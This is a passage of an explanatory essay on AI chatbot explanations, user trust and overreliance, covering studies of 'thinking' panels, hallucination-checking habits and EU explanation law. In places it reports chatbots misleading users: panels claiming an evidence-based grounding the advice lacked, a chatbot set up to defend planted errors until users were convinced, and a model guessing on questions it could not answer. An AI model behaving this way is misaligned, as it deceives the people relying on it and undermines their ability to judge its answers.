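Some "thinking" displays contain no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested short statements of a chatbot's aims or values, which they say commercial chatbots increasingly display. In the study, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. The chatbot gave one suggestion for each problem. Before each suggestion, about a third of the participants saw a five-second panel stating that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic, another third saw one about expertise, and the rest saw no panel.

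GPT-4o wrote both the panels and the suggestions. One person who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents saw a panel describing the guidance as based on evidence and psychological studies, and a suggestion to set aside regular time for calls or visits. The researchers used the same prompt for everyone's suggestions, so nothing in the experiment made this advice more expert than the advice other people received.

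The panels still changed people's impressions:

| | Empathy panel | Expertise panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

The empathy panel made the chatbot seem warmer and more emotionally responsive than no panel did, and the expertise panel raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points. Competence ratings did not differ measurably. Cox and colleagues' claim that people saw the chatbot with the expertise panel as competent is based on participants' comments.

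The result for trust is weaker than the one for emotional responsiveness. Only one of the four statements that make up the trust score mentions trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The researchers also tested seven outcomes, and after correcting for that many tests, the trust result (p = 0.04) would no longer be significant, while the result for emotional responsiveness (p = 0.003) would be.

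The pause may also have contributed, since only people with a panel watched five seconds of apparent thinking. One of them thought the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Others were disappointed when an ordinary suggestion followed a promising panel. A panel can show a statement about expertise before bad advice as easily as before good advice, but the experiment measured impressions of the chatbot, so it can't show whether the panels would make people follow bad advice.

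### What people say they do

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. The online survey focused on hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. Thirty-eight percent of users said they always check ChatGPT's answers, 51 percent said they check some of them, and 11 percent said they never check.

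About half of the people reported that knowing about hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31 percent described a significant loss. Eleven percent described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation. One of them trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80 percent when it had to be correct. This fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh whether checking is worthwhile.

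People probably overstate how much they check. Some participants in the survey said they always verified ChatGPT's output, then admitted to using its summaries uncritically. On Ding's website, people rarely looked at the citations, although they may have checked the answers in other ways. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Ryser and colleagues similarly found that 62 percent of their users skip verification at least some of the time.

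The survey also affected the trust it was measuring. It included an example of a hallucination, and a few people wrote that reading the example had made them lose trust in ChatGPT. They had evidently used ChatGPT until then without noticing such errors, or without knowing to look for them.

### What people do when someone records it

Liu and colleagues recorded behaviour directly in their experiment with planted errors. Seventy-seven people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot's help, while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers then used software to group similar stretches of activity, and compared the groups with how much the errors had affected each person's finished work.

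In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the article and trip tasks, people who read the task carefully at the start tended to show less overreliance. In the ranking task, the most reliant people returned to the chatbot for each item, while the less reliant read its reply once and then finished the ranking themselves.

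Some of these links are partly automatic, because anyone who pastes a paragraph also pastes its errors. The researchers also searched 154 groups of activity and kept 54, of which only 18 had clearly high or low overreliance. Nobody has yet tested whether the patterns predict overreliance in other people and tasks.

The pattern most relevant to explanations came from only nine people. They paused for a long time during the ranking task, as if in doubt, then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot, yet still relied on it heavily. One wrote that they "discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so people who questioned an error received more arguments for it.

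The tasks resembled ordinary use, but the conditions were artificial. Participants had 15 minutes per task and had to use the chatbot, and its replies never acknowledged a mistake.

The donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied show when chatbots searched the web and which pages they cited. The text of a conversation doesn't show whether the user opened those pages or acted on the answer. The evidence that explanations change how often people accept right and wrong answers comes from experiments, most of them lasting a single session, as does the evidence on how often people open sources. None of these experiments followed people through months of use, or followed professionals who used explanations in their daily work.

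### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Participants in an experiment are usually asked to judge answers to questions they didn't choose, with the explanation already on the screen. A ChatGPT user asks their own question and may have to click to see a source. They might check the answer more carefully because it matters to them, or less carefully because nobody has told them to evaluate it.

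Researchers often choose study questions that the system answers correctly only 50 or 60 percent of the time. Current chatbots do much better on ordinary questions. OpenAI put GPT-5's error rate at about 10 percent in 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that on financial, medical and legal questions, two GPT-5.6 models gave replies with at least one factual error 62 to 68 percent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

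Suppose, to invent some figures, that people accept 80 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, whatever the system's accuracy. For every 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | System 60% accurate | System 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 480 of 600 | 760 of 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 240 of 400 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 640 | 780 |
| Correct decisions if people accept everything | 600 | 950 |
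| Share of rejected answers that were right | 43% | 90% |

Discrimination is 20 points in both columns. Compared with accepting everything, people's judgement leads to 40 more correct decisions with the weaker system and 170 fewer with the stronger one.

If a warning lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 5, people using the weaker system would catch 80 more errors and reject 30 more right answers, a net gain of 50 correct decisions. With the stronger system, they would catch only 10 more errors and reject about 48 more right answers. A warning that succeeded in the laboratory would therefore do harm in use, unless accepting a wrong answer is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

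People would probably not keep rejecting a fifth of the answers from a system that is nearly always right, and they would have less reason to check them. Suppose they come to accept 98 percent of the 95 percent system's right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. They would then make 936 correct decisions per 1,000 instead of 780, but they would also accept 45 errors instead of 30. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't measure this loss of vigilance, because it happens only when errors are rare.

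Rare errors also give people little chance to learn when to be suspicious. Someone who asks such a system five questions a day and thoroughly checks every tenth answer would find an error about once every 40 days. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, has said the company will advise users to double-check until its models are provably more reliable than human experts in every field, Free Press Journal reported. Users will find that advice harder to follow as the models approach this standard.

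The remaining errors often look like ordinary answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge. If that rate applied to the 50 questions per 1,000 that the stronger system can't answer, users would get about 30 wrong answers and 20 replies without a guess. Those 20 replies would be useful, but they might also lead people to assume that the model never guesses.

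### What the law requires companies to explain

European law gives people some rights to information about AI, but few concern the answers of an ordinary chatbot. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act (2024) has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require providers to give reasons for any output, so someone who asks a chatbot about Brazil's population has no right under this article to know why it answered "No".

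The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) goes further when software makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic refusal of credit is a typical case. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 22 generally also lets the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

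Lawyers have long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of the particular decision, because only the regulation's non-binding preamble mentions one. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, which is also what participants in the study by Maruf and colleagues most often chose to ask about.

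The words "actually applied" bring the duty close to requiring a faithful explanation. A language model's persuasive argument for refusing the contract would probably not satisfy the duty if the argument was unrelated to how the company calculated the score.

The GDPR's rule may not cover decisions that a human makes with a system's help, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of them. It applies to most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit. Someone who suffers serious adverse effects from such a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A present-day applicant to a school like St George's could rely on this article even if an admissions officer had made the final choice. The Act's rules for these uses were originally due to apply from August 2026,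 but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Neither law requires a company to show anyone a reasoning trace. Article 14 of the AI Act does require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. But it sets no test of whether an explanation reduces that tendency, so a company could comply while giving explanations that increase it.
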